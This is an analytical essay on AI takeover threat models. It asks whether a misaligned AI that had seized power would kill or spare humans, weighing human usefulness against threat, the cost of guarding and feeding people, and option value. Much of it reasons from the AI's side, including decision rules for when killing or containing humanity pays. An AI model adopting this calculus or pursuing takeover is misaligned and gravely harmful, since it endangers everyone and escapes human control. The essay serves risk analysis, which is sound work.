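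Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured unrest by counting demonstrations, riots, general strikes and revolutions. For leaders who relied on a small group of supporters, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest over three years increased the risk of losing office by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cut that risk by about half. Oil alone cut it by about 20 percent, and the estimates were no longer statistically significant when the model also included foreign aid.

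Rulers who don't need people's work seem freer to act against them. But the study measures how long leaders stay in office, not how many citizens they kill. Even a dictator rich in oil needs soldiers, officials and oil workers, many of whom have family among the people he rules. An AI with enough robots might need nobody, so evidence from human rulers may understate how much protection people would lose.

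### The four combinations

Usefulness and threat can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Different groups of people could fall into different combinations at the same time. For example, an AI might need a few million technicians long after it had stopped needing anyone else.

People who are *useful and dangerous* have some bargaining power. Killing them would deprive the AI of what they produce, and attacking them could provoke the strikes and sabotage it fears. It would do better to make concessions, watch them closely and automate their work. But a frightened ruler may still kill workers it needs, as the SS did in occupied Poland in 1943 after uprisings in ghettos and camps.

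People who are *useful and harmless* are a captive workforce. The AI has a reason to keep them alive and no security reason to kill them, although it might treat them terribly. Human conquerors have often been in this position with the people they conquered. Patel suggested to Shulman that conquerors spare populations because much of a territory's value is in its people. An AI would have that reason only until its robots were good enough to replace human workers.

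Humans are most likely to be killed when they are *useless and dangerous* to the AI. Killing them would remove a risk without reducing the AI's output, so the only practical deterrent is the chance that the attack goes wrong. Some threats protect people better than others. An army that could retaliate at once gives the AI a reason to hesitate, but people who might build a rival in twenty years give it a reason to attack and can do little to stop it.

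The threat of retaliation might also stop deterring AIs. Shulman notes that they may not care much about losing individual copies of themselves. If they had a small, remote base from which they could rebuild an industrial civilization, they could accept a war that destroyed nearly everything else. He calls such a base a very extreme technological demand. Until it existed, surviving weapons could still protect people whose work the AI no longer needed.

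The AI has no security reason to kill people who are *useless and harmless*, and no economic reason to keep them alive. Their fate depends on whether it has even a slight preference for them to live, and on whether its industry is ruining the planet's environment.

Since people start out both useful and dangerous, they pass through the most lethal combination only if they lose their usefulness first.

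### Two declining curves

To compare usefulness with threat, both need the same unit. Suppose usefulness is the share of its yearly output that the AI would lose without human labor, and that a successful human attack would destroy one year's output. A threat of 1 percent a year then costs the AI 1 percent of a year's output on average. If both start at 1 percent, usefulness halves every two years and threat halves every year, then after $t$ years

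$$U(t) = 1\% \times 2^{-t/2}, \qquad T(t) = 1\% \times 2^{-t}.$$

After four years, usefulness is 0.25 percent and threat is about 0.06 percent, so the AI would lose four times as much per year by killing everyone as it would gain. If the two rates of decline are swapped and nothing else changes, usefulness is about 0.06 percent and threat is 0.25 percent, and the gain from killing everyone is four times the loss.

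The starting values are for an AI that has already automated nearly everything. If the AI took over earlier, human usefulness could start close to 100 percent and would take much longer to fall below the threat humans posed.

The example also assumes that threat keeps halving forever, which is doubtful if people never forget how to build AI. The last column of the table below shows what happens if threat never falls below 0.05 percent a year.

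| Years | Usefulness | Threat | Threat with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

With the floor, usefulness falls below threat after about 8.6 years, even though threat declined twice as fast to begin with. More generally, if usefulness starts at $U_0$ and halves every $h$ years, it reaches a floor of $f$ after

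$$t = h \log_2\left(\frac{U_0}{f}\right)$$

years. Lowering the floor tenfold delays this by only 6.6 years in the example. So if usefulness eventually falls to nothing and threat doesn't, people always end up less useful than dangerous.

The AI might still spare them. If the chance of a successful human attack never fell below one in a billion a year, a floor in the spirit of Christiano's estimate, the curves would cross after about 47 years. By then the danger would be so slight that almost any reason to spare people would outweigh it. A floor of 0.05 percent a year would give the AI a stronger reason to kill them, because it amounts to roughly a 5 percent chance of a successful attack over a century.

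The size of the possible loss matters too. If people could destroy fifty years of output instead of one, each percentage point of threat would count fifty times as much. Even without a floor, threat would then outweigh usefulness for the first eleven years of the example. An AI that expected to rule for millions of years would have far more to lose, so a small chance of human success is not enough reason to dismiss Soares's argument. But the AI could also lose that future in a failed attempt at extermination, so it would have to compare the danger of leaving people alive with the danger of attacking them.

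If a capable AI takes over early, the threat humans pose probably declines faster than their usefulness. Disarming and watching people mostly requires control of weapons and communications, most of which the AI would already have gained in taking power, while replacing physical labor might take another three to ten years. Usefulness is more likely to decline first if the AI takes over late, when robots already do most of the work, and its hold on power is still insecure. An AI with that much industry would have little to fear from people alone, so the insecurity would most likely come from a rival AI that people could help.

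## Counting the cost of keeping people alive and contained

Even harmless people need food, power, land and a livable climate, which take resources an AI could use for other purposes. The AI may also want to guard them. Providing all this slows the growth of its industry, and this delay is most of what Greenblatt and Christiano are counting when they express the AI's loss from sparing people in billionths and trillionths.

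### Food and power

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, calculates in its *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts. Food energy alone would take about 7 percent of that, while keeping people at their present standard of living would take the full 12 trillion watts.

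Growing the food takes much more energy than it provides. If crops turn about 1 percent of sunlight into food, the fields need some 80 trillion watts of sunlight, only 0.04 percent of what reaches Earth. A study by Ravi Kopparapu of NASA, described on the website Centauri Dreams, found that even 30 billion people with a high standard of living could run on far less solar energy than the planet receives. But a new ruler would have only the power stations and farms that existed when it took over, and people would be using most of their output.

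### Land and a livable climate

Farms and pasture cover more than a third of the world's land, and an expanding AI would probably want much of that for solar panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* works out a minimal solar power system, with thin panels built to last only a year, and finds that energy supply need not stop an economy from doubling within weeks. Covering all the world's land with such a system would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, or 500 times what humanity uses now. That is nine doublings from today's level, so if output doubled every year, the AI would run out of land in nine years.

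If the AI left a third of the land to people, it would give up a third of that power. It would also run out of land about seven months sooner and then have to expand elsewhere.

Heat sets another limit at about the same time. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025) calculates that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years if its energy use kept growing exponentially. An automated industry could reach that point much sooner. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so waste heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the temperature by about 2.4 percent, or roughly 7°C, before allowing for melting ice or extra water vapor. Reaching that level from today's 12 trillion watts would take about ten doublings. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than reactors, because most of the sunlight they catch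 would have warmed the ground anyway.

To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to cap its industry there and grow in space instead. How much this set it back would depend mostly on how quickly it could build in space. If it later enclosed the sun, it could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, which Yudkowsky calculates would take 0.45 billionths of the sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, to argue that the smallness of the loss would not give the AI a reason to accept it.

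### Guards

Military planners have a rule of thumb for how many guards a hostile population needs. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) compares the number of soldiers and police with the number of inhabitants in several past operations. The British had about 20 for every 1,000 people in Malaya in 1952, and about the same in Northern Ireland. At that ratio, the world's 8.3 billion people would need 166 million guards.

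This force would be expensive for an AI in its first years. It would need about 160 million robots, eight times the 20 million that might replace the people who keep the AI's industry running. At Binder's price of $30,000 a robot, the force would cost about $5 trillion. Even if factories were already making 10 million robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would need about four years to build it, and none of those robots would be building factories. If each robot did the work of four people, about 40 million would be enough.

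The rule is shaky. Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and they vary widely. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, while the American constabulary in occupied Germany had only 2.2, about the same as ordinary policing in the United States. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes the use of Quinlivan's ratio in the debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where it implied 500,000 foreign troops. But the institute also analyzed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won.

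*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces that rely on coercion need more troops per inhabitant than those that try to win people over, which would be a disadvantage for an AI that rules by fear. It also finds that protecting and controlling a whole population takes more troops than going after the enemy directly.

Automated surveillance could make the most difference here. An occupying army has to patrol everywhere partly because it doesn't know who its enemies are. An AI that could follow everyone through cameras and microphones, as Shulman expects, could send its robots only where they were needed. The number of guards would then depend on how many people resisted. If one person in 10,000 was resisting at any time, assigning ten guards to each would take 8.3 million guards.

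| Basis for the estimate | Guards per 1,000 people | Guards for 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 166 million |
| Punjab | 5.7 | 47 million |
| Occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Ten per resister, one person in 10,000 resisting | 1 | 8.3 million |

Watching people would also use power. If it took an average of 10 watts of computing per person, watching everyone would take 83 gigawatts, roughly the output of 80 large nuclear reactors. An AI could save some of that power by shutting down phones and the internet, but any people it still needed would then get less work done.

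The lower half of the table seems more realistic than Quinlivan's 20 per 1,000 for a population that had already lost its weapons. The American constabulary was policing a country whose army had surrendered. But it aimed only to keep public order and control the black market, not to stop anyone from secretly building a superintelligence. An AI might also recruit human police, as occupiers usually do. It would then need fewer robots, though the recruits might change sides.

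### What a delay costs in the long run

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this delay is probably the largest part of what the AIs would lose, and so he estimates the total loss at well under a billionth of their eventual resources. Christiano had earlier guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. He thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

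These tiny fractions come from comparing Earth with everything an AI could reach in space. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach, and an AI that sets out later will get to fewer of them. Ord calculates that anything leaving Earth now could affect a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years at most. Waiting a year shrinks that radius by about one light-year, and since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost is about

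$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{5 \text{ billion}}.$$

A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's billionth corresponds to a delay of five years, and his trillionth to slightly less than two days. Ord finds that the share lost per year is much the same for spacecraft traveling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster. That share depends on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

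Ord estimates that each year of delay would lose three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second, so a month's delay would lose billions of stars. An AI that valued each star equally and cared nothing for people would want those stars, even though they are a tiny fraction of the total. But because the fraction is so small, an AI wouldn't need to care much about people to find sparing them worthwhile.

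### Why the same cost looks large at the start

In its first years the AI owns one planet, and the reachable universe is no help in paying for anything. Suppose its industry would double every $d$ years if it reinvested everything. Keeping people costs a fixed amount each year, which at the start is a share $c$ of what the AI could otherwise reinvest. If the industry starts at size $K_0$, its size after $t$ years is

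$$K(t) = K_0\left[(1-c)\,2^{t/d} + c\right].$$

After several doublings the last term hardly matters, and the industry is smaller by the share $c$ than it would have been without people. This is the same as running late by

$$d \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)$$

years. With Binder's doubling time of one year, the delays and the long-run losses are as follows.

| Cost of people at the start, and later shortfall in industry | Delay | Share of reachable universe lost |
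|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 1 in 70 billion |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 1 in 33 billion |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 95% | 4.3 years | 1 in 1.2 billion |

People consume four-fifths of today's output, and according to Binder, most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would therefore put the AI near the bottom row, with its industry about a twentieth of the size it could have been. The long-run loss would still be less than a billionth. Greenblatt's delay of under a month fits the top row, which implies that either most people would be much poorer or the AI would wait until its industry had grown before fully supporting them.

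Supporting people takes more resources if their share grows along with the economy. Binder estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. After ten years it would have grown 64-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold if it had doubled every year. It would then be four years behind, a delay that loses slightly less than a billionth of the reachable universe. People would be living in extraordinary luxury by then, so keeping them alive would require far less.

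The long-run figure of "a billionth" is a share of everything the AI might ever own, so it is little help in judging whether the AI has the resources for 50 million guards next year. Applying it to decisions made in the AI's first years is a common mistake. But if the AI is patient and has no rivals, the long-run figure is the right one to use even at the start, because the AI loses only time by growing more slowly.

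Delay matters far more if the AI has a rival. Binder points out that in an economy doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. An AI that fell one year behind an equal rival would have half the rival's industry and might lose a war as a result. If keeping people alive raised its chance of losing everything by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 1 percent of its future, which is 50 million times the one part in 5 billion it would otherwise lose from a year's delay. Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that race each other to expand and can't agree to slow down.

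His other exception is an impatient AI, for example, one that valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait. He adds that such an AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won, and would be more open to deals with people.

### Keeping fewer people, or only records

An AI with a weak preference for preserving humanity could satisfy it by keeping only a small population. A habitat for 5,000 people would need half a megawatt of food energy, or about 7 megawatts if its residents used power at today's rate. It would also need 100 guards, at 20 per 1,000 people. The AI could let the oceans boil outside, but only if it could build a sealed habitat that lasted for generations, which nobody has yet done.

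Greenblatt ranks the options by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving Earth would use the most, though he thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in a shelter would use less. Scanning their brains and running them as uploads (digital copies of their minds) would use less still, and he thinks it might take a trillionth or less. Storing a scan without running it would use almost nothing.

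Such low resource requirements make the survival of the human species more likely, but they help the people alive at the time much less. If the AI kept 5,000 people and let the rest die, humanity would avoid extinction, but more than 99.9999 percent of people would be dead. Anyone who argues that people would survive because keeping them alive takes so few resources therefore needs to say how many would be saved. The problem is worse early on, because the AI could maintain a small habitat from the first day but could not yet feed and guard billions.

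People disagree about whether uploading counts as survival. Greenblatt counts it as survival if people consent to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise.

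## Weighing the value of waiting before an irreversible killing

Killing everyone would be permanent unless the AI had stored brain scans, which might let it rebuild people. An AI that was unsure what it would need later might wait solely because it couldn't undo the killing. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for dams, roads and factories.

### Damming a valley

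Suppose a government can dam a valley and get electricity worth $100 million. If left alone, the valley would be worth $160 million if its plants turn out to contain a valuable drug, and $20 million if they contain nothing useful. If both are equally likely, the average is $90 million, so a planner who compared averages would build the dam.

But suppose botanists will know the answer in a year, and a year's delay would cut the value of the dam to $95 million. A government that waits has an even chance of keeping a valley worth $160 million or building a dam worth $95 million, which averages $127.5 million. Waiting is therefore worth $27.5 million more than building at once.

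Waiting is worth so much here because a dam is very hard to undo. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) point out that reservoir banks can collapse when the water level drops, and that muddy rivers fill reservoirs with sediment, so removing a dam doesn't bring back the old valley. They also discuss Yellowstone's geysers. A government that keeps them as a national park can later repeal the law and drill for geothermal power, but it can't get the geysers back after drilling.

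The idea that preserving something has extra value while we are still learning about it goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (1974). They called this quasi-option value, which later writers often shorten to option value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible acts too often, even if they don't mind risk.

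Let $D$ be what the dam would be worth next year and $P$ what the untouched valley would be worth. In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified,

$$\text{option value} = E[\max(D, P)] - \max(E[D], E[P]),$$

where $E$ means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after the botanists report, and the second is the value of choosing on averages alone. In the example, option value is 127.5 − 95 = $32.5 million, and subtracting the $5 million lost to delay leaves the $27.5 million gain. Option value can't be negative, because a government that knows the answer can always make the choice it would have made without it. But if the botanists were never going to report, waiting would gain nothing and would lose $5 million. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis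 and the Environment* likewise concludes that delay is pointless when nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's 1990 paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the revenue lost by waiting would exceed the value of learning the price. Waiting is also less attractive if a competitor is about to take the market.

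An AI deciding whether to kill everyone faces a choice like the government's decision whether to build the dam. But the government risks only a year's electricity by waiting, whereas the AI might permanently lose control to people. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on acting early can't be recovered but waiting allows irreversible warming.

### What an AI might later want people for

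Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) gives the longest list of reasons for an AI to wait. It addresses a hostile AI directly and advises it to postpone every irreversible act at least until it has stopped improving itself. Some of the arguments rest on the possibility that hidden observers are testing the AI. Others concern uses the AI might have for people, mostly of four kinds.

People might be useful as *workers*, since they heal, reproduce and do complex thinking on very little energy. Turchin suggests they could sort garbage, but admits that nanotechnology could do it more efficiently. They might also be a source of *knowledge*, because each person has unique information that would be nearly impossible to reconstruct. An AI might want them as *subjects of study* if it expected to meet alien AIs. It could try to guess what those were like by simulating how civilizations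 come to build AI, and humanity is its only example. It might also keep people for *bargaining*, in case another AI or an alien civilization wanted them alive.

Turchin adds that an AI's creators know which goals they meant to give it. This is a weak reason for a misaligned AI to spare them, because an AI that wants paperclips need not care what its designers wanted. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) argues more convincingly that training might have given an AI goals it doesn't fully understand. The AI could therefore be wrong about what it wants, and should be sure of its goals before doing anything it can't undo.

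Their open letter also makes the option value argument by name. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should keep its options open, because it should expect to learn far more than it knows now. They ask whether sparing people would really take more resources than killing them and reviving them later. If the AI is determined to kill people, they ask it to first make sure it can revive them.

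One commenter answered the letter in the role of an AI that cares nothing for people. This AI said it would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure, since that would use few resources. But it would eventually work out the best strategy, and people shouldn't expect its uncertainty to save them for long unless they really were useful. This is a good reply, and the commenter accepts that waiting makes sense at first.

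Another objection is that remote possibilities cancel out, because people might turn out to be useful but might also rebel. Turchin replies that they don't, because an AI can reverse a decision to spare people but not a decision to kill them. He is right as long as waiting doesn't weaken the AI's ability to kill them.

An AI might also ignore such small considerations. Turchin thinks that working through all his arguments might take more computing power than the AI would gain by killing people and using their atoms. In that case, it could spare people and put off considering the arguments until it ruled a galaxy. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observes that human organizations almost never pursue extremely tiny priorities well, even those that require few resources. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

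### The decision for a single year

An AI deciding whether to wait one more year can use a simple rule. It should wait if

$$p \times b + k > c + h,$$

with all the quantities as shares of everything it could ever own:

- $p$ is the chance that during the year it learns it needs people;
- $b$ is what it would lose if it needed them and they were gone;
- $k$ is the risk it saves by killing people later rather than now, since an attack may become safer as the AI gets stronger;
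- $c$ is a year's upkeep, including guards;
- $h$ is the chance that it loses control by waiting.

Both $k$ and $h$ concern the loss of everything, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as an average loss of one millionth.

Suppose $k$ is zero, upkeep is one billionth, and the chance of losing control is one in a million. Suppose also that the AI has a one in a thousand chance of learning that it needs people, and that it would then lose 1 percent of everything if they were gone. The expected gain from waiting is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which is about ten times the expected loss of about 0.000001.

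Nobody has measured any of these inputs. Turchin considers it safe to say that people are worth 1 percent of all the AI's resources, a thousand times the gain from waiting in the example, but he doesn't derive the figure.

Upkeep hardly matters with these numbers. Even if it were a thousand times higher, the benefit of waiting would be five times as large. Upkeep would matter a great deal to an AI racing a rival, which is in the same position as Pindyck's firm when a competitor is about to enter the market. If a year's upkeep reduced the expected value of such an AI's future by 1 percent, that loss would be a thousand times the benefit of waiting, and the AI would do better to kill.

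Setting $k$ to zero is unrealistic for an AI that has just taken power. If an attack this year would fail one time in 100, and an attack next year one time in 200, then $k$ is 0.005. That is 500 times the value of possibly needing people, so the AI should wait even if people were quite dangerous. But it would be waiting for a safer moment to attack. Turchin similarly argues that any attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance and make a shutdown more likely. He thinks a shutdown would be a billion times worse for the AI than doing without the atoms in people's bodies.

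The rule also assumes that the AI learns something by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds the dam. The case for waiting is weaker when a developer can learn only by developing. An AI could learn most of what it needed by doing research while people were still alive. It might have to test whether its factories could run without people, but it could do that by locking the workers out for a month.

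### How fast the reasons for waiting fade

$p$ should fall as the AI learns more about what it needs, and $h$ should fall as its power becomes more secure. The table starts from the example's figures and leaves upkeep at one billionth a year.

| Chance of needing people halves every | Chance of losing control halves every | Waiting stops paying after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 6.6 years |
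| 1 year | 1 year | 13 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 27 years |

In the first row, the AI becomes confident that it doesn't need people while they still pose a small threat, so it kills them for its own security. In the last row, the threat almost disappears long before the AI finishes learning. People then survive until the chance of needing them is worth less than a billionth a year, because their upkeep is the only remaining reason to kill them. All three rows have the same starting values, so the twenty-year difference comes entirely from how quickly the threat declines relative to the chance of needing people.

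The last row probably describes security better, since an AI that took over early could disarm people quickly. But $p$ might not fall smoothly. A superintelligence could settle some questions, such as whether it would ever want human garbage sorters, just by thinking for a few months, but it might not know for millions of years whether it would meet aliens who cared about people. If a year of thinking cut $p$ a hundredfold, $p \times b$ would be one ten-millionth, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile unless $h$ had also fallen at least tenfold that year.

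Upkeep might fall as well, because feeding the same number of people takes a smaller share of a bigger economy. Turchin's main argument relies on this. He accepts that people's usefulness to the AI is small and will shrink, but thinks the gain from killing them will always be smaller still. An AI that had colonized half the galaxy would have little use for the Earth's atoms. But his conclusion requires people's usefulness to shrink more slowly than the gain from killing them, and his only reason to expect this is the number and variety of possible uses.

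### A small chance of losing everything

Adding $c$ and $h$ treats a certain loss of one millionth as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. That is reasonable for an AI that values every star equally. But an AI that would be almost satisfied with one galaxy would hardly notice the upkeep, while losing control would still be a disaster for it, so it should ignore the upkeep and compare the risks.

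Yearly risks also add up. At one in a million a year, the chance of losing control at some point in a million years is about 63 percent.

Attacking people is also risky, however. Suppose an attack has a one in 100,000 chance of going so badly that the AI loses everything. That equals the risk of living with people for ten years at one in a million a year. If the yearly risk never fell, attacking would lower the AI's total risk only over periods longer than ten years. If the yearly risk halved every year, the total future risk from people would be only two in a million, and attacking would be five times as risky as leaving them alone forever.

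Including the option of never killing favors human survival more than the one-year rule does, because that rule only compares killing now with killing next year. But attacks may become safer for the AI over time. If it could eventually kill everyone with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, even a small lasting danger from people would be a reason to do it.

Turchin doubts that an AI would ever be in a position to kill people for security. While it depends on human power plants, killing everyone would shut it down. Once it can do without them, he expects it to exist in a form people can't reach, such as a cloud of tiny machines in the ocean. He thinks there would be very little time between these two stages, and probably none. That is plausible if the AI moves straight to nanotechnology. But an AI that relied on ordinary robots and factories could be self-sufficient for years while people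 could still damage it. His argument also leaves out the danger that people would build a rival AI.

### Keeping thousands instead of billions

Under the rule so far, the AI either spares everyone or kills everyone, but it could also spare some people and kill the rest. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard conclusions about option value need changing when a developer can choose how much to develop.

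A hostile rejoinder to the open letter, also titled *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, accepts that an AI might one day find a use for people. But it argues that the AI wouldn't need billions of them, just as a few thousand three-toed sloths would be enough to preserve that species. The AI could keep a similar number of people in a space habitat and cut off their life support if they caused trouble, whereas billions of people on Earth might build another AI. The rejoinder adds that Miller and colleagues offer no calculation to show that reviving humanity would take more resources than maintaining it.

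Fisher and Krutilla provide some support for this from conservation, observing that society worries little about the death of one animal but a great deal about the loss of the last breeding pair, because the species' genetic information is lost with it. They do show that the chance to learn increases the fraction of a wilderness worth preserving, but for humanity the increase in the number of people worth keeping alive might be from nobody to a few thousand.

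Suppose 5,000 people would preserve 99.9 percent of whatever the AI might need from humanity. Sparing the other 8 billion would then protect only the last 0.1 percent, a gain of 0.00000001 a year. If nearly all of the danger comes from those billions, $h$ is still about 0.000001, a hundred times the gain. Under the rule, the AI would do better to kill them, although killing the last 5,000 would still be a mistake. Option value would protect the billions only if about a tenth of what the AI might need could be supplied only by a population of billions.

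| Possible need | What might be enough |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to about 100 million people at first, far fewer later |
| Knowledge | Selected specialists, or scans of their brains |
| Study | A few thousand people, or scans and genomes |
| Bargaining | Whatever the other party wants |

Labor is a partial exception, because a small population can't grow quickly. A population of 5,000 that doubled every 25 years, which is fast for humans, would take about 300 years to reach 20 million. An AI that feared a solar storm might wreck its robots would therefore have a reason to keep a large reserve of workers. But even a reserve of 100 million people would leave out almost 99 percent of humanity.

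The AI's best reason to spare everyone is that it may later have to bargain with aliens. Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they met were remnants of an exterminated civilization, and would trust the AI less if they were. Fisher and Krutilla compare restored landscapes to copies of paintings, which lose most of their market value as soon as collectors suspect a forgery. Anyone who cared about the people now alive might care just as little for replacements. But this reason applies only if the AI expects to meet aliens and expects them to care how many people it has killed.

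Storing genomes and brain scans would take even fewer resources. Turchin calculates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humanity. If an AI must kill, he recommends that it do so as late as possible and reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. The scenario *AI 2027* also includes stored brain scans.

If the scans were good enough, $b$ would shrink from everything the AI might lose for lack of people to just the resources needed to rebuild them. Suppose rebuilding them took one ten-millionth of the AI's resources. With $p$ at one in a thousand, waiting would gain the AI one part in 10 billion of its resources, less than a year's upkeep. Miller and colleagues' request that the AI first learn how to revive people could therefore delay the killing while the technology was missing. Once the technology worked, option value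 would give living people very little protection.

### Why delay alone doesn't make survival permanent

Option value depends on what the AI doesn't know, and the AI keeps learning. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will ever need people, its yearly chances of discovering that need can't add up to more than 1 percent. So the yearly chance $p$ could stay at one in a thousand for only about ten years. By then the AI would either have found a need for people or be nearly certain that it had none.

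If the AI did find a need for people, they would be useful again, but only until something else could do the job better. If it didn't, the gain from waiting would shrink toward zero while people still used land and power. Once the AI had finished learning, keeping people alive would have no option value to outweigh even the smallest upkeep.

A remote possibility such as meeting aliens could keep $p$ slightly above zero for millions of years. That might be reason enough for the AI to preserve a small habitat or an archive of scans for that long, but it gives the AI little reason to spare billions of people, since it could keep the same option open with far fewer.

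People might also survive because killing them wasn't worth the effort. Turchin imagines them as garbage that the AI never bothers to clear away. But an AI that gave people so little attention would not slow its industry to keep the planet livable for them. To survive permanently, they would need some protection that didn't weaken as the AI learned more, such as even a slight preference on its part that they stay alive.

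## Judging what would protect people who are neither useful nor dangerous

An AI that people can no longer help or threaten could still kill them as a side effect of its industrial expansion. It might spare them if it cared somewhat about them, or if someone else who cared about them offered it something in return.

People might also survive if the AI had no wish to expand. Humans mostly ignore plankton, and plankton do well enough, but loggers also ignore rainforest beetles while destroying their habitat. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky doubts that AIs would stay modest. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. No developer could do that after a takeover, but Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless successor to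 do its work. An AI that has seized the world is also unlikely to be unambitious, although it might have acted only to stop people from switching it off.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano argues from humans, the only known example of highly intelligent minds. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them, and he is confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this. He takes Soares and Yudkowsky to expect an AI to spend less than a trillionth, which for humanity would be about $100 a year. In his view, they therefore have to explain why an AI would be a million times less kind than people are.

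Such faint kindness could arise without anyone designing it. Being very slightly kind barely affects an animal's survival or reproduction, so natural selection is unlikely to remove the trait. AI companies train their models to imitate human writing and reward them for at least appearing kind, which seems a more promising start than evolution gave humans. Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and the more separate preferences it has, the more likely one of them is for people's welfare.

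Soares argues in *niceness is unnatural* that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently. In a very different mind those details would differ, and people probably wouldn't recognize the result as niceness. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents behind human kindness, including the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks this list supports his own case, because if ten separate features each made humans kinder, other minds probably have a few such features of their own.

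The objection Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that training could remove any kindness that gets in the way. He replies that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's scores. Kindness probably wouldn't lower a customer service assistant's scores, but it might lower those of an AI trained to win wars or bankrupt competitors.

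In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt relies less on kindness, because other parties might also offer the AI something in exchange for keeping people alive. But he thinks respecting what existing intelligent beings want is a fairly natural motive. If humans came across aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, he doubts that humans would do anything as bad as killing them.

Alignment could still be hard even if concern for people came this easily, though one reader objected that developers would then only have to strengthen it. An AI could care enough about people to slow its industry for a month and still take over the world, because giving up the takeover would mean losing nearly everything else it wanted.

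### What else might satisfy a caring AI

Yudkowsky takes his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 further. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he would buy only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things. By the same reasoning, an AI wouldn't choose to preserve humanity just because doing so took few resources. But humanity would hardly be a random item to an AI that people had built and trained on their own writing. A reply under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise holds that humanity as a whole is too conspicuous for the comparison to settle much.

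A more serious worry is that an AI could satisfy its concern for people better with something other than living people. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter people to suit its other preferences.

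Suppose an AI wanted "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, which they don't present as predictions, to show that the phrase has many meanings and that people would like few of them.

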